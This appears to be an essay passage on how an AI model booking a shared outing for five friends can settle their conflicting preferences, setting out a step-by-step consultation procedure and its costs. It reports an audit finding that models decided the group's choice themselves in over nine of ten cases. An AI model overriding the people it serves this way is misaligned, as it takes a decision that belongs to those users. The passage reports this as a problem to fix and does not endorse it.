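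A company has a respectable reason not to decide this trade-off itself. OpenAI writes that if its models chose which instructions to obey by the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But if a company stays out of the choice, its models may make it instead of the friends. In Du's audit, the models did so in more than nine out of ten cases, and not always in the same way. A company that wants to leave the decision to users has to instruct its models to ask all of them.

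### A procedure for the free day

One such instruction could work as follows for the five friends.

1. *Settle the personal matters.* The assistant privately asks everyone the same questions: what they can't do, what they have already arranged, and whether they would sometimes rather do something alone. Eva replies that she wants to keep her museum visit unless she likes the group's plan. From then on, only she can cancel it.
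2. *Check whether reasonable rules disagree.* The assistant collects the ratings and uses code to apply majority rule, the additive rule and the least-misery rule. If all three chose the same outing, it could simply propose that one. Here they choose three different ones.
3. *Show the group the outcomes.* It writes that most people like the hike best, that the boat trip has the highest total and is everyone's second choice, and that nobody rates the museum below 6. If Eva agrees, it adds that the hike would be a very bad day for one person.
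4. *Ask before booking.* It asks all five, not just Ana, how they want to choose. They reply privately, so that nobody has to answer after seeing what the others want. It also tells them which default it will use if they don't agree.
5. *Let the overruled member object.* Before it pays for anything, it privately tells anyone who would do badly what it is about to book. An objection makes the group reconsider once, but it isn't a veto.

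Suppose Chloe and Dev hadn't realised how much Eva would hate the hike, and now want the boat. Ana and Ben still want the option with the most votes to win. Since the five don't agree, the assistant applies the default it announced, the additive rule, and makes a cancellable booking for five on the boat. Ana is now among those overruled, and she can object too. She would have to explain why one extra point for each of four people should outweigh Eva's five, and she may decide that objecting isn't worth it.

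If the default had been majority rule, the four would have gone hiking and Eva would have gone to the museum, because the vote never covered her visit. She might have been lonely there, but she would have had a much better day than on the trail.

Current models can probably handle the middle steps of this procedure, which are setting out the options and asking for a decision. The three models that Du tested did both almost every time the prompt told them to. The scheduling tests in Muses-Bench showed that it is harder for models to contact five people separately, keep their answers private and announce an agreement only when there is one.

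### The cost of asking

The procedure takes time because each friend has to answer at least two messages, and the booking has to wait for the slowest reply. Somebody on a plane could hold up four people while the last places on the boat sell out. The assistant can set a deadline and make a refundable reservation in the meantime, but a decision as small as buying an ice cream doesn't justify the procedure. Too many questions are also a problem because, as OpenAI warns, people who must confirm every trivial step may get into the habit of approving everything, including the important requests.

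Asking can also put pressure on the person it should protect. Eva's friends can easily guess whose day the hike would ruin. She may say she doesn't mind, because she would rather be miserable on a trail than be the reason her friends missed it. Private replies reduce this pressure but can't remove it in a group of five. The right to object helps confident people most, so it is weaker protection than it seems.

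A default that everyone knows in advance avoids much of this. If the assistant always rules out anything that somebody rates below 3 and then picks the option with the highest total, it books the boat, and Eva never has to argue her case. Nobody can accuse her of spoiling the hike, since the same rule would have protected Dev. But members who know the rule can exaggerate more effectively, and any default treats a low rating the same way whether the reason is a bad knee or boredom. If the company doesn't publish the default, the friends can't object to it, and they are no better off than when the model chose for them.

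When the assistant asks the group how to choose matters more than how many questions it asks. It should ask when the friends set up the chat, before anyone has suggested an outing, because the question is then closer to the choice that Buchanan and Tullock had in mind, and one answer can cover the whole week. If it waits until the ratings are in, the question becomes another vote on the hike. The assistant could offer the published default and let the group change it if all five agree. It could then apply the rule without further discussion to lunches and anything else that is cheap or easy to cancel. It would go through the full procedure only when the rules give different results and a mistake would be expensive, irreversible or very unpleasant for someone, as the hike would be for Eva.
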